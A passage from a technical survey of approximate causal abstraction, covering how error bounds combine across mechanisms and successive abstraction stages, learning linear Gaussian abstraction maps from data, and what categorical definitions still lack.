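If an abstraction is mechanism-level, the errors of its squares add up to a bound on the error of every do-query, because the diagram for a query uses each mechanism at most once. As in the exact case, this greatly reduces the number of checks. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. If a model has 20 mechanisms and each square has an error of 0.05, the bound is 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

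Measuring the error for a query directly avoids this problem, since the result includes any cancellation. But it gives less information about other queries. In the chain, the error is 0.02 for setting X and 0.1 for setting Y. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) similarly distinguishes between kinds of question, defining a separate error for each layer of Pearl's hierarchy. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) lets the modeller choose how to combine the errors from different interventions and environments.

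When a neural network and the high-level model are both deterministic, the total variation error for a given input is either 0 or 1. One failed swap therefore makes the worst-case error 1, so the worst case is usually uninformative. Interchange intervention accuracy, the score used in the experiments on trained networks, is 1 minus the average error.

Perrone also defines an average version of a divergence, in which a fixed distribution supplies the inputs. For total variation, this weights each input's error by its probability. If X is a fair coin, the coarse mechanism for Z has an average error of 0.06 over the values of Y that the chain produces. Average errors also add along a chain, provided each mechanism's error is averaged over the values that normally reach it. An intervention can change those values, so a mechanism with a small average error can still be badly wrong when someone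 sets a rare value.

### Several abstractions in a row

Researchers often simplify a model in stages and would like to bound the total error by the sum of the errors at each stage. Rischel and Weichwald, in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that KL divergence doesn't guarantee this bound. Their example is a model of a room with two air conditioners. Under a particular intervention, removing the influence of one unit gives a KL error of 0.22, and then removing the influence of the other gives an error of 0.39, but the overall error is 1.52. KL errors add along the mechanisms of a model, but bounding the error across successive abstractions by their sum requires the triangle inequality, which KL doesn't satisfy. Rischel and Weichwald instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much information one sample gives about which of two distributions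 it came from. With this distance, the stages have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37. They prove that the overall error never exceeds the sum. Each abstraction in their category of causal models also includes a channel that specifies how to carry out each high-level intervention at the low level, so their error is the kind in the last row of the table above.

Beckers and colleagues study combinations of two stages, one an approximation and the other an exact abstraction. If the exact abstraction comes first and the approximation has error α, the combined error is at most α. The bound is kα if the approximation comes first, where k measures how much τ can magnify distances. For example, suppose the distance between any two different patterns of 33 votes is 1, while the distance between two group totals is the difference in votes. Then τ can turn a distance of 1 into a distance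 of 33.

Total variation distance avoids this factor because applying τ can't increase the distance. In the chain, we can first change the fine table so that Z equals 1 with probability 0.8 for both Y = 1 and Y = 2, which introduces an error of 0.1. Merging the two values of Y is then exact, so the total error stays at 0.1. Beckers and colleagues give examples of approximate abstractions that can't be split into an approximate step followed by an exact one.

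### Learning the translation from data

So far, the translation τ has been given. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) learn it from data without any interventions. They describe a causal model as a functor from a category with two objects, one for the noise and one for the variables. An abstraction is a natural transformation between two such functors, so it involves one square for the whole model instead of one for each mechanism.

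Their algorithms assume that both models are Gaussian and that τ is linear. They look for a matrix V with

VᵀV = I and VᵀΣ_L V = Σ_H

where Σ_L and Σ_H are the covariance matrices of the low-level and high-level variables, and Vᵀ is the translation. The first equation means that embedding a high-level state in the low-level model with V and translating it back with Vᵀ changes nothing. The algorithms minimise the KL divergence between the high-level distribution and the translated low-level one, which is zero when the second equation holds.

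One experiment ran each algorithm 50 times on each of 90 generated abstractions: 30 from 12 variables to 2, 30 from 12 to 4, and 30 from 12 to 6. Each algorithm was given the low-level variables belonging to each high-level variable and had to find the weights. The algorithms matched the distributions well in all three settings, but with only two high-level variables, the weights they found were often far from the true ones.

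For example, suppose L₁ and L₂ are independent with variance 1. Then 0.6L₁ + 0.8L₂ and 0.8L₁ + 0.6L₂ both have variance 1. We can't tell from the distribution of the high-level variable which formula is right, but raising L₁ by 1 raises the result by 0.6 in one case and 0.8 in the other. A good fit to observational data therefore doesn't bound the error under intervention. In Lorenz and Tull's terms, the algorithms test only the query in which nobody intervenes. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that the solution isn't unique, and that agreement under intervention follows only if the algorithm finds the true abstraction.

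They also used brain scans of one adult, reducing 45 regions to 14. The method recovered the correct translation, but only the low-level data came from the scans. They generated the high-level data from a translation they had chosen. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) extends the approach to networks of models. In simulations with ten models each, the extended method never reported an abstraction where none existed, and it found nearly all the real ones when allowed up to 100 attempts at each.

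### What the categorical definitions still lack

Lorenz and Tull consider approximate abstraction important for machine learning but leave it to future work. They suggest requiring the two sides of each consistency equation to be close, but they do not choose a distance. With a worst-case distance, part of their theory would carry over easily. The error of an open query is then the largest error among its concrete versions, so downward and upward abstractions would still correspond when the interventions cover every value.

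Mechanism-level abstraction is harder to relax because it also requires an exact match between diagrams. Suppose the noisy transmission line from the earlier example corrupts a 0 with probability 0.10 and a 1 with probability 0.11. A high-level model that leaves out the message and uses an error rate of 0.105 is wrong by only 0.005. But the high-level mechanism for the error still has no matching low-level diagram. A distance between channels can't measure this failure, since the syntax category contains no probabilities and so doesn't distinguish weak arrows from strong ones.

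None of these works combines a categorical definition with an error bound estimated on a real pair of models. Rischel and Weichwald prove a bound and calculate it for an invented example. They also propose estimating a model's error by having a player judge whether the result of an intervention came from the model or the real system, but they report no such experiment. D'Acunto and colleagues use real data for only one of the two models, and the experiments on trained language models measure accuracy without a categorical bound.

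Extra testing alone would not be enough to estimate a worst-case bound for a large network. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of swaps from the same source would fail. The worst-case error could still be 1, because a single untested swap might fail.
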